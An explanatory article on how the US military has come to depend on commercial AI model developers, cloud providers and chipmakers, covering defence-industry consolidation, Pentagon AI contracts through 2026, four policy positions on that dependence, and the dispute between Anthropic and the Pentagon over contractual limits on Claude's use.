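# Military reliance on commercial AI companies: concentration, compute and capability shaped by civilian markets

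## How defence supply and the AI industry came to overlap

Military reliance on commercial AI companies means that armed forces depend on AI models, cloud services and computer chips from firms that sell mainly to civilians. In the United States, the best documented case, service members and civilian defence staff use military editions of Gemini and ChatGPT to write plans and fill in forms, and analysts and planners run commercial models on classified networks. Most other military equipment comes from specialist firms, which build products such as submarines and fighter aircraft to the government's requirements and have almost nobody else to sell them to. The AI industry grew largely outside that system, through private money and civilian demand, and the two came into regular contact only in the late 2010s.

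### One buyer, few sellers

The defence industrial base is the set of firms and public facilities that design, make and maintain what a military uses. The phrase seems to have entered common speech during the Korean War, according to the Congressional Digest's *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (2026). Official definitions are broad. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) includes every organisation that supplies the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025), from builders of aircraft carriers to suppliers of office laptops. The Service's longer study, *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (2024), also includes university laboratories and government-owned factories. Under these definitions, a chatbot company becomes part of the base when it starts working for the Pentagon.

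In everyday use, the phrase refers more narrowly to weapons makers, above all the prime contractors, which hold the main contract for a weapon and manage the subcontractors. The five that received the most money in fiscal year 2023 were Lockheed Martin ($61.4 billion), RTX, formerly Raytheon ($24.1 billion), General Dynamics ($22.9 billion), Boeing ($20.1 billion) and Northrop Grumman ($16.3 billion).

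The federal government is the dominant buyer of these firms' weapons, a condition economists call monopsony. It also writes the rules under which they can sell abroad. The White House, in *Strengthening the United States’ Defense Industrial Base* (2026), therefore treats the government as in effect the industry's only source of demand. Much of what the government orders has no civilian use, so a firm can develop a working product and still have no market for it if the Pentagon loses interest or Congress cuts the budget.

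Defence supply has one buyer and often one seller, so there is no market price to use as a guide. *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (Department of Defense, 2022) reported that the department usually awards 50 to 60% of its contract money in competitions with at least two bidders, but only 15 to 40% for major weapons and equipment. Without competing bids, officials estimate what the item will cost and add a profit calculated under extensive regulations. *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* (Rogerson, 1992) attributed this practice to the goods themselves, which are often one of a kind and so technically advanced that only one firm can make them.

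The government and its suppliers also face a problem that economists call hold-up. Once one side has made an investment it cannot easily move elsewhere, the other can exploit that dependence. A shipyard that has spent heavily on tooling for a new submarine cannot sell the submarine to anyone else, so the government could demand a lower price halfway through or threaten to walk away. A sensible shipyard foresees this and hesitates to invest. The Pentagon has responded by paying for much of the research itself and writing contracts that cover suppliers' costs, partly to build a reputation as a reliable customer. The government is also at risk when only one shipyard is qualified, because it cannot easily switch suppliers.

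The Pentagon is an unusual customer for a firm that can sell elsewhere. The White House quotes a 2023 Pentagon assessment that low-volume orders, long gaps between them and over-customised specifications have made the department "an unattractive customer", especially for small businesses. Major weapons programmes now take about 12 years on average from their start to a first usable capability, while the leading commercial AI model can change within weeks.

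### The layers of an AI service

An AI service rests on several layers, which people in the industry call the stack, and different firms dominate different layers.

Chips are the bottom layer of the AI industry. Nvidia designs most of the processors that developers use to train and run large models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The chips run in data centres, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers, operate data centres at the largest scale. Oracle is a smaller rival with a long history of government work.

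The next layer is the cloud, where providers rent out computing power and storage so that customers need not own the machines. The main American providers are the companies just named; Amazon's cloud business is Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level, and a supplier needs clearance at the right level before it can handle military data. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers secret data. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

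AI models run on the cloud and produce text, code or analysis in response to a request. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, Anthropic makes Claude and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. These four companies keep their best models on servers that they or their cloud partners control, and customers pay for access. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, works on open-weight models, and Nvidia publishes some of its own.

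The top layer is the application, the part that the user sees. It may be a plain chat window, but in military work it is often a larger system built by an integrator, a firm that combines other companies' models and the customer's data in one product. The best-known integrator is Palantir, a data-analysis company. Its Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform, uses models from several developers. The Pentagon's own portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, gives the whole department access to commercial chatbots.

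A military rarely deals with a model developer alone. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American practice, describes a chain in which the developer supplies the base model, a cloud company provides computing power, an integrator designs the workflow, and the armed forces set the task and act on the result. Some firms fill several of these roles. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, trains a frontier model and sells the finished application. Anthropic, which had no classified cloud of its own, reached the military's classified networks through Palantir.

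An AI developer trains a model at great expense, then sells access to millions of customers, of whom the military is one. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis by a US military lawyer, starts from the observation that earlier military technologies grew out of security needs and federal money, while industry pays for most AI and develops it for civilian uses. The AI executives Bowne surveyed and interviewed found the Pentagon attractive as a customer, but its contracting process put them off.

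### From wartime planning to five prime contractors

The separation between defence and civilian industry is fairly recent. During the Second World War, government planners dictated the terms on which American industry made weapons, allocating scarce materials and setting prices and wages, as Toh and Mullins (2026) recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. The firms they directed were often makers of civilian goods.

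After the war the government kept paying for research, and much of the computer industry began with that money. Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the companies that gave Silicon Valley its name, opened in 1957 and made silicon components under defence contracts. Military demand drove commercial technology in this period. In the 1950s and 1960s the Pentagon bought transistors and early integrated circuits with little regard to price, which let manufacturers improve their methods and reach efficient volumes before a civilian market could have supported them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a Pentagon office that funds risky research, financed the network that became the internet.

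That relationship weakened on both the government's side and the contractors'. Toh and Mullins write that, from the end of the 1970s, the government handed more and more technology development to private companies and shed its own capacity to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected commercial competition to deliver faster and cheaper innovation. Meanwhile, federal spending on defence research shrank relative to the economy, and since the end of the Cold War it has stayed below its earlier share of national income. Other firms also came to build relatively less on the prime contractors' inventions. The White House cites research by Howell and colleagues, who found that other firms now cite the prime contractors' patents about half as much, in relative terms, as in the early 1990s.

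In the autumn of 1993, at a Pentagon dinner that people in defence call the Last Supper, deputy secretary of defence William Perry told about two dozen defence company executives to plan for a lasting fall in military spending. He expected half of their companies to be gone within five years.

Mergers followed quickly. The Department of Defense puts the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors at 51 before the consolidation and 5 after it. Other counts start higher. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *The rise of the military-technology complex*, gives more than 75 firms, though it draws on the same 2002 commission report as the Pentagon, so the gap presumably comes down to which firms one includes. Nobody disputes the five at the end. The Pentagon also counted suppliers by type of weapon:

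| Weapon type | US suppliers in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For missiles and aircraft, the entire decline had happened by 1998. It is unclear whether it raised prices. The Pentagon acknowledged that studies had found no strong link between consolidation and the price of weapons programmes, and was more concerned about fragile supply and weaker incentives to innovate.

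A second change, which bears more directly on AI, is that Pentagon spending on major weapons has shifted towards companies that specialise in defence. Before the Last Supper, these specialists received about 5% of that spending, while companies that made both civilian and military goods received roughly two-thirds. Specialists now receive 60%, an increase too large to be explained by differences in definition. Commercial firms outside aerospace receive 9%, though this figure may not be strictly comparable with the earlier two-thirds. From 1993 until at least 2007, no major company from outside the defence sector entered it.

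Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, opens an influential essay with the dinner and calls the resulting split between commercial innovation and defence a "Great Schism". Palantir sells itself as the remedy, so he has a commercial interest in this account. The dinner helps explain why there are so few aircraft makers, but not why the founders of search engines and social networks stayed away from defence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives a simpler explanation for their absence, which is that they were making too much money from consumers and businesses to bother. Politics widened the distance, first over the wars in Vietnam and Iraq and then in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the government had been hacking technology companies to spy on people. The money for modern AI would probably still have come from civilian markets even if the prime contractors had never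 merged.

Palantir was an exception. It was founded in 2003 and received about $2 million in early funding from In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence agencies. By 2008 it was doing business with national security agencies.

### Project Maven and the military cloud

The Pentagon launched Project Maven, its first large attempt to bring in the AI industry, in 2017. The project aimed to use commercial AI to produce targets and other battlefield intelligence at scale. Early work centred on software to pick out objects in drone video. The military had far more of this video than its analysts could watch. Google was the main industry partner.

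The arrangement lasted about a year. Google withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested against the company's involvement. Palantir took over its contract, and Microsoft and Amazon later took on Maven work too. The episode showed that a commercial supplier with a large civilian business could leave a military project because its staff objected, which is hard to imagine at a missile manufacturer. It also showed how quickly other companies would take its place. Toh and Mullins, who favour rebuilding the government's own capacity, see a missed opportunity because the public argument was about automating war, and hardly anyone asked whether the Pentagon should be outsourcing this kind of work.

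In 2018 the Pentagon also invited bids for JEDI, a ten-year cloud contract worth up to $10 billion that would put much of its computing with one provider. Google dropped out of the bidding a few months after leaving Maven. Microsoft won in 2019, Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. In December 2022 it instead chose four companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, for a successor called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, under which they compete for individual orders at every level of classification. The new contract made Google a major military supplier again and gave the Pentagon access to the commercial clouds on which frontier models would later run.

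### Who supplies what now

The Pentagon began buying frontier models on a large scale in July 2025, when its Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to help develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task with several steps instead of answering a single question. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, as Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The Intercept later sued for records of the military's dealings with the four companies, and Biddle (2026) described those dealings in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

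In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. By May 2026 over 1.3 million people had used the portal, and by July almost 1.7 million had (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The May figure, at least, counts everyone who had ever used it, so it is a poor guide to how many rely on it day to day.

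DefenseScoop reported in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) that, of the original four companies, only Anthropic had a model in classified use at that stage, through Palantir. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with a much longer list of companies to put their technology on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7.

Reports from that day list either seven companies or eight, and both counts were accurate when published. The morning press release named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and outlets including The Washington Times (2026) reported those seven. Some hours later the office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer announced that Oracle had joined. Breaking Defense updated its story that afternoon, and the War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists eight. SpaceX had absorbed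 xAI by then, as the Office of Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to the Pentagon, so the May list includes three of the four firms from July 2025. The fourth, Anthropic, is absent because the Pentagon had barred it as a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on the use of Claude. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

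Only some of the eight companies offer competing frontier models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the group as a mixture of open-source suppliers, developers of proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Not all of the companies with agreements had working systems in place. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already under contract while others were still settling details. An OpenAI spokesperson said in a report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) that the company's tools were not yet running on classified defence networks.

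ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, for work up to Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Ten days later Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of September. He also indicated that Maven Smart System users now had both ChatGPT and Grok, and called it a mistake that the Pentagon had ever been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). These claims come from the official in charge of the change, and Toh and Mullins, writing in late October, still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

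| Company | Main role for the military | July 2025 award | On GenAI.mil | May 2026 classified agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model | Yes | No | No |
| Google | Model and cloud | Yes | Since December 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Model | Yes | Since August 2026 | Yes |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Model | Yes | Since August 2026 | Yes, as SpaceX |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud | No | No model of its own | Yes |
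| Microsoft | Cloud | No | No model of its own | Yes |
| Oracle | Cloud | No | No model of its own | Yes, added later that day |
| Nvidia | Chips and open-weight models | No | No | Yes |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | No | No | Yes |

Neither list includes Palantir, although many military users access these models through its software. Neither includes any of the five big prime contractors, which still receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money each year. The AI companies' share is much smaller. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted a little over $5.8 billion earmarked for nine notable AI firms in the last fiscal year, out of a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion.

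## Four views of military reliance on commercial AI

Almost nobody in this debate wants the armed forces to stop buying commercial AI. People disagree about how fast to buy, how much a government should inspect or build for itself, whether a supplier may refuse certain uses, and what a country should do when every leading supplier is foreign. Their views fall roughly into four positions, though some people hold parts of two.

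### Buy from the market

The argument for buying from the market begins with the claim that private investors spend far more on AI than a public programme could, so a military that develops its own models will get worse ones, and get them later. The fullest version of the underlying case is *The Defense Reformation* (October 2024), the "Great Schism" essay by Palantir's Shyam Sankar, which sets out 18 theses. Sankar (2025) attached the essay to his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* and blamed the schism on how the Pentagon behaves as sole buyer.

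Sankar writes that officials take two years to budget for a project and often use cost-plus contracts, which pay a supplier's costs plus a fee. These contracts reward time spent, so a supplier gains little by finishing early or finding a cheaper method. He says companies that can sell elsewhere leave, and the rest come to resemble their customer. His main counterexample is SpaceX, which he credits with cutting launch costs by 85%. He writes that NASA estimated the company's rocket would cost $4 billion to develop, and SpaceX did it for $400 million. He allows that cost-plus may be the right way to buy an aircraft carrier.

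Sankar values civilian sales because they show that a firm can compete and because they pay for research that taxpayers would otherwise fund. In his comparison, five large American contractors earned an average of 73% of their 2023 revenue from defence, while five Chinese contractors earned 27%. Buyers of the Chinese firms' civilian goods, including Americans, therefore help pay for Chinese weapons, much as buyers of American cars and cameras once helped pay for American weapons.

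He wants companies to risk their own capital on research instead of charging it to the government. He also wants parts of the Pentagon to compete with one another, and federally funded research centres to stop recreating products that industry already sells. He dismisses the fear that a company might switch off its product in wartime as a "tired excuse" for excluding commercial firms, because a contract can guarantee continued service. He doubts that officials can solve vendor lock-in, where changing supplier costs so much that the buyer stays with one it would rather leave, through planning. He thinks they should instead set several companies to work on the same problem, require the systems to work together from the start, and let the best design emerge.

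Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have made similar demands, and they too have money at stake. Nine notable AI companies raised their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, though the five big prime contractors still spend far more on political influence.

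Much of this programme became official policy on 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy signed by Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than those of "imperfect alignment", a phrase that in AI usually refers to models that do not quite behave as intended. His orders included:

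- getting the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and making this a primary criterion for choosing models;
- drawing on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI infrastructure;
- convening a board every month with power to waive any requirement that is not in statute;
- demanding modular systems with documented interfaces, so that another firm can replace a component without the prime contractor's help;
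- putting an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits, into AI contracts within 180 days.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has made using several suppliers central to the policy. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, he starts from the view that the department has historically deployed too little AI and must now spread it quickly across the workforce. Michael told a conference in March that users' workflows were very similar across frontier models and that the models might converge, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026). Ideally, he wanted every option at first and fewer later. By May he was promising that the military would never again be "single-threaded" on one model, according to Defense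 One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026).

Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive who sells cloud services to the government, also supports using several suppliers. Michael argues that the Pentagon can do this because the models are alike, while Waldron thinks it has to because they differ. Waldron told the reporters that code generation, data analysis, supply chains and targeting would probably call for different models at any given time, and that the leading model might change within six months.

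In *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), Joshua Marcuse, director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, extends the argument from models to the machines that run them. CNAS, the Washington think tank that published the essay, takes no institutional position. Marcuse notes that the GenAI.mil portal went live 54 days after the launch order, and that Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. He calls this "commercial parity", meaning that the government gets the same product at the same time as everyone else, whereas a year earlier many vendors had planned to charge it extra for upgrades.

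Marcuse expects any one laboratory's lead in models to be brief and the lasting contest to be over chips, electricity and data centres. He argues that military demand for computing far exceeds anything the government could own, so the Pentagon should move away from isolated, government-only clouds and find secure ways to use ordinary commercial ones. He also considers commercial clouds harder for an enemy to knock out. The drawback, he acknowledges, is that the Pentagon increasingly competes with the domestic economy for scarce chips and power. He still considers sharing one market-driven system the only affordable way to keep a technical edge.

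### Rebuild public capacity

Margaret Mullins, who advised the deputy secretary of defence from 2023 to 2025, agrees with Sankar that defence procurement is broken. But in *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security*, Mullins (2026) argues that Washington has already tried the reforms technology executives now propose. Laws passed in 1994 and 1996 cut military-specific requirements and made commercial products the default choice. Between 1989 and 1999, the government's acquisition workforce also shrank by half. From 2001 to 2015 it grew by 21%, while contract commitments grew by 43%. Fewer officials, with less guidance, had to run more complicated contracts. The defence department had also outsourced many information technology jobs and lost people who could have judged the new products.

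Mullins thinks such losses are hard to reverse. Between 1981 and 1987, the Pentagon contracted out almost 40,000 service jobs on military bases to save money. The contracts were often poorly drafted and left the government liable for extra costs, so it frequently paid more than its own staff would have cost. When the contracts ended, the Pentagon could not take the work back because the people who knew how to do it had left.

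She also doubts that new suppliers will stay focused on military needs. Venture investors dislike long, expensive research with an uncertain result, so their companies tend to move towards products with a civilian market. Her example is Palantir, which began with software for intelligence analysts and now licenses a commercial product to companies and agencies. She considers such growth good on the whole, but thinks firms that answer to investors are unlikely to meet all of the department's needs. She does not expect them to keep the market open either. Anduril has bought nine companies since 2017, and Palantir has bought seven since 2013.

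Sankar wants the Pentagon to imitate a competitive market as closely as it can. Mullins replies that defence, with one dominant buyer and high costs of entry, will never be a normal market, so the government must create and manage whatever competition there is. Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* argues that a sole buyer has little practical power if it lacks technical data or cannot move the work to another firm. It therefore recommends that officials ask whether credible alternatives will exist both at the first award and throughout a system's life.

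Toh and Mullins apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that the military mostly rents its AI, so it has limited capacity to control or oversee the models, algorithms and data that guide its operations. Their main example is the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon has the data it would need to check how proprietary systems perform. They cite a September 2025 Army memo, which listed "critical deficiencies" in an AI-enabled battlefield communications system, as a possible sign that the military's control is already weakening.

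Robert Dees, a retired Army major general, reaches a similar diagnosis, but he fears that the United States will lose, whereas Toh and Ayoub fear that the military will harm civilians and privacy by using systems nobody has properly checked. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) writes that closed models give a few private firms "effective veto power" over how the country can use AI, and that a change in corporate policy could interrupt the military at a bad moment. China and its partners can adapt open models such as DeepSeek's for any purpose. The United States designs its own weapons and builds its own ships, and Dees sees no reason to treat AI differently.

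Their recommendations are compatible but differ in emphasis. Dees wants high-performing open models that the United States and its closest allies can control, audit and deploy without outside permission. The government might lead the work itself, do it with trusted research institutions, or commission open-weight models for defence. Mullins wants a formal process for deciding what the Pentagon should build and what it should buy, and more acquisition officers, systems engineers and technologists to carry out those decisions. Toh and Mullins would begin with the data systems that models learn from and process. They accept that this will be less efficient and more expensive at first, and do not propose a full break from commercial suppliers. Toh and Ayoub want more operational testing, contracts that give the Pentagon enough data for audits, and a commission to study whether models built only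 for the military would be safer.

### Let suppliers set some limits

The third position is mainly Anthropic's. Its chief executive set it out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), while the Pentagon was threatening to remove the company from its systems. Amodei accepts that the government makes military decisions and says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. He asks to keep only two uses out of the contract: mass surveillance of people within the United States, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

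He objects to fully autonomous weapons largely on engineering grounds. He argues that today's frontier models are not reliable enough, and says Anthropic will not knowingly supply a product that endangers American troops and civilians. He supports partly autonomous weapons of the kind used in Ukraine and thinks fully autonomous ones may eventually prove critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He says fully autonomous weapons would also need oversight and safeguards that do not exist yet.

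Amodei argues that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of a person's life, and can do this for a very large number of people. In Amodei's view, this is legal only because of that gap in the law, and it is incompatible with democratic values whether or not it is legal.

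The case for excluding autonomous weapons would therefore weaken as models improve, while the case for excluding surveillance would strengthen unless Congress changes the law.

Amodei recommends that the contract name the excluded uses in advance, so that nobody has to seek the company's approval during an operation. He accepts that the Pentagon may prefer another supplier and has promised to keep Claude available during a handover. He said the two exclusions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

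Some outside analysts give this position qualified support. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calls it problematic to leave such decisions to private firms, but also argues that the Pentagon's assurance processes, the checks that a system is safe and does what it should, are too weak to support its claim to be the sole judge. The author is especially worried that the department has given itself a reason to prefer vendors with fewer restrictions while it cannot independently verify what any vendor delivers. On this reasoning, supplier limits are a stopgap, and the case for them weakens as the government's own testing improves.

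### Build national or allied alternatives

A military outside the United States and China that buys a frontier model depends on both the developer and the developer's government. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) make this argument about national cyber defence in *Sovereign by necessity*, and much of it applies equally to an army that uses the same models for planning or intelligence.

One view is that frontier models now matter to both attackers and defenders of computer networks. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models, so almost every other state gets them as a foreign service. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off that service within days, when an export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. A contract with the supplier offers little protection, because the supplier is obeying the law. A country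 could therefore lose its best tools for defence while attackers keep near-frontier capability through open-weight models or by abusing ordinary commercial accounts.

Woodward and Rogoyski use satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that allies will duplicate a capability that one state controls, because that state's assurances are never fully credible. They think the problem is worse for AI, since private firms own the models and also owe duties to shareholders and creditors.

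Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, describes the same anxiety as a trend across many countries. Governments are looking for suppliers they trust and building up domestic ones, even where this costs more or means using less mature technology. The institute also argues that high defence spending could help smaller AI industries reach a workable scale, as Cold War contracts helped Silicon Valley. It expects the AI industry to become more fragmented, with more countries able to compete in some part of it. This view is mainly a forecast, which the institute calls inevitably speculative. Its recommendations are for businesses, and it does not address the governance or ethics of military AI.

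Despite the title of their paper, Woodward and Rogoyski do not advise most countries to train their own frontier models. They judge this unrealistic, since the cost of the leading edge grows two to three and a half times a year and the necessary engineers are scarce. They recommend a set of cheaper measures instead. Governments should:

- use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and test the switch between them and a fallback regularly;
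- store an open-weight model at home, with enough computing power to run it, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars;
- adapt open-weight models to national languages and needs, for less than $10 million each;
- pool computing with neighbours, and train people who can evaluate and operate the models;
- negotiate with producing governments for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

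A cut-off would then leave a country with weaker AI, but it would still have some.

### Where the views overlap

Everyone quoted here who discusses the number of suppliers thinks relying on only one is a mistake. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that their advice to dependent states is much the same as the White House's advice to American agencies. In NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, the White House told the national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

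Open-weight models also have supporters with different reasons for wanting them. Michael described them as an important new avenue for the Pentagon, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*, which summarised a television interview. He sees them as an addition to a range of suppliers. Dees wants them to escape the developers' terms of use, and Woodward and Rogoyski want them as a safeguard against a foreign government. A model that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others. Chinese open weights, for example, could protect a European country against an American export order, but they would hardly satisfy Dees, who wants models under American and allied control.

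The complaint that the government lacks expertise also crosses party lines. Mullins served in the Biden administration. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, which praises President Trump's AI policy, likewise argues that federal agencies lacked the staff and technical capacity to foresee how AI would develop.

The sources also agree on technical design. Hegseth ordered documented interfaces that let outsiders replace a component. Marcuse, in the CNAS essay, wants to free agencies from proprietary data formats that tie them to one vendor. Georgetown Law's concern about missing technical data is consistent with these aims. Even Sankar, who distrusts architectures that officials design in advance, wants interoperability from the start.

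The views divide differently over who should set the rules. Michael says one private company cannot control the military's policies, and Dees says much the same. Toh and Mullins quote Michael's remark and share his unease about Silicon Valley's role in war, but they doubt that signing up more technology companies will resolve it. Toh and Ayoub are closer to Amodei on which uses of AI are acceptable. They think large-scale analysis of Americans' personal data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, and they warn that automated targeting without enough human oversight may violate the laws of war.

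### Where they part

The table compares the positions on the main disputed points. The Anthropic statement is about two uses of one company's product, so it does not address some of the wider questions.

| Disputed point | Buy from the market | Rebuild public capacity | Let suppliers set some limits | Build national or allied alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main danger? | Falling behind rivals | Depending on systems the state cannot inspect or direct | Unreliable weapons, and surveillance that the law still allows | A foreign government cutting off access |
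| Who decides on permitted uses? | The government, within the law | Elected officials and accountable commanders, with stronger oversight | The government, except for a few uses excluded by contract | Each state, under its own law |
| Do contracts secure continued access? | Yes | Only if the state also has expertise and real alternatives | Anthropic offered an orderly handover | Not against an order from the supplier's government |
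| Should the state build its own models? | Rarely | In some cases | No stated position | Adapt and run models at home, but do not try to train frontier models |

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Sankar and Mullins both say the Pentagon lost touch with commercial technology in the 1990s. Sankar attributes this to too much government control and Mullins to too little government capacity, and there is some evidence from that decade for each explanation. Another dispute is about how easily one model can replace another. If Michael is right that models are largely interchangeable, the Pentagon can manage its dependence by choosing among vendors. If the data and software built around a model make it hard to replace, adding more model developers will help less.

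The disagreement over contracts arises partly because the two sides have different risks in mind. Sankar is responding to the fear that a company will choose to switch off its product, which a well-drafted contract does address. Woodward and Rogoyski are worried that a government will order the company to do so, which a contract cannot prevent. An allied defence ministry has more reason to fear such an order than the Pentagon, which has little reason to fear one from its own government.

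People also disagree about how much it matters to have the newest model. Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a determined state can always build last year's model and that much routine defensive work does not need a frontier model, although they warn against relying on older models for everything. A public or allied model is a reasonable choice if a delay of some months rarely changes the result of a military task, but if it often does, the case for buying from the market is much stronger. Delay probably matters less for filling in forms than for finding flaws in an enemy's software.

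The facts about the two uses Anthropic excluded are less clear. The Pentagon said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or of removing people from targeting decisions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides might mean different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance". Officials also told Axios, in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), that it was impractical for the military to argue over individual uses with a supplier, before or after the fact. Amodei answers that the exclusions were fixed and few. The Pentagon also says that an Anthropic executive raised concerns after the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, but the company denies it.

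Even if everyone accepted the same facts, they would still disagree on other questions, such as whether a company should restrict lawful uses of its products. Michael has called it undemocratic for a company to impose limits stricter than the law, because elected governments make the law and companies answer to their owners. Amodei holds that a supplier remains responsible for what it knowingly sells, and that some lawful uses can damage a democracy. Toh and Ayoub share much of his concern about surveillance but want Congress to address it, with a law that would stop agencies from buying personal data that the constitution or a statute protects. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei about surveillance and still think that Anthropic was the wrong body to prevent it.

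Another question is how much risk to accept for the sake of speed, and on whose behalf. Hegseth's strategy accepts some errors to stay ahead of an enemy. Toh and Ayoub reply that soldiers and civilians bear the consequences of those errors, and they would delay some systems to test them. Allied states face a similar choice about how much money and performance to give up for independence from Washington, and two governments that agree on how likely a cut-off is could reasonably choose differently.

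## Who decides what a military may do with a commercial model

In 2026 Anthropic and the government fought over whether a company can sell a model with limits on its use, and what officials may do to a company that will not remove those limits. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers or that a company may turn down military work. The disagreement began in contract talks in the autumn of 2025 and has so far led to two federal court rulings, one favoring each side. Sworn statements in those cases also describe in unusual detail how much control a developer keeps over a model once the military has it.

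### From a contract clause to a removal order

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used other companies' platforms to access Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic's terms let these users analyse foreign intelligence, run offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout this period. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history, which neither side contested, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

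The bans did not worry the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its AI office awarded the company the July 2025 contract.

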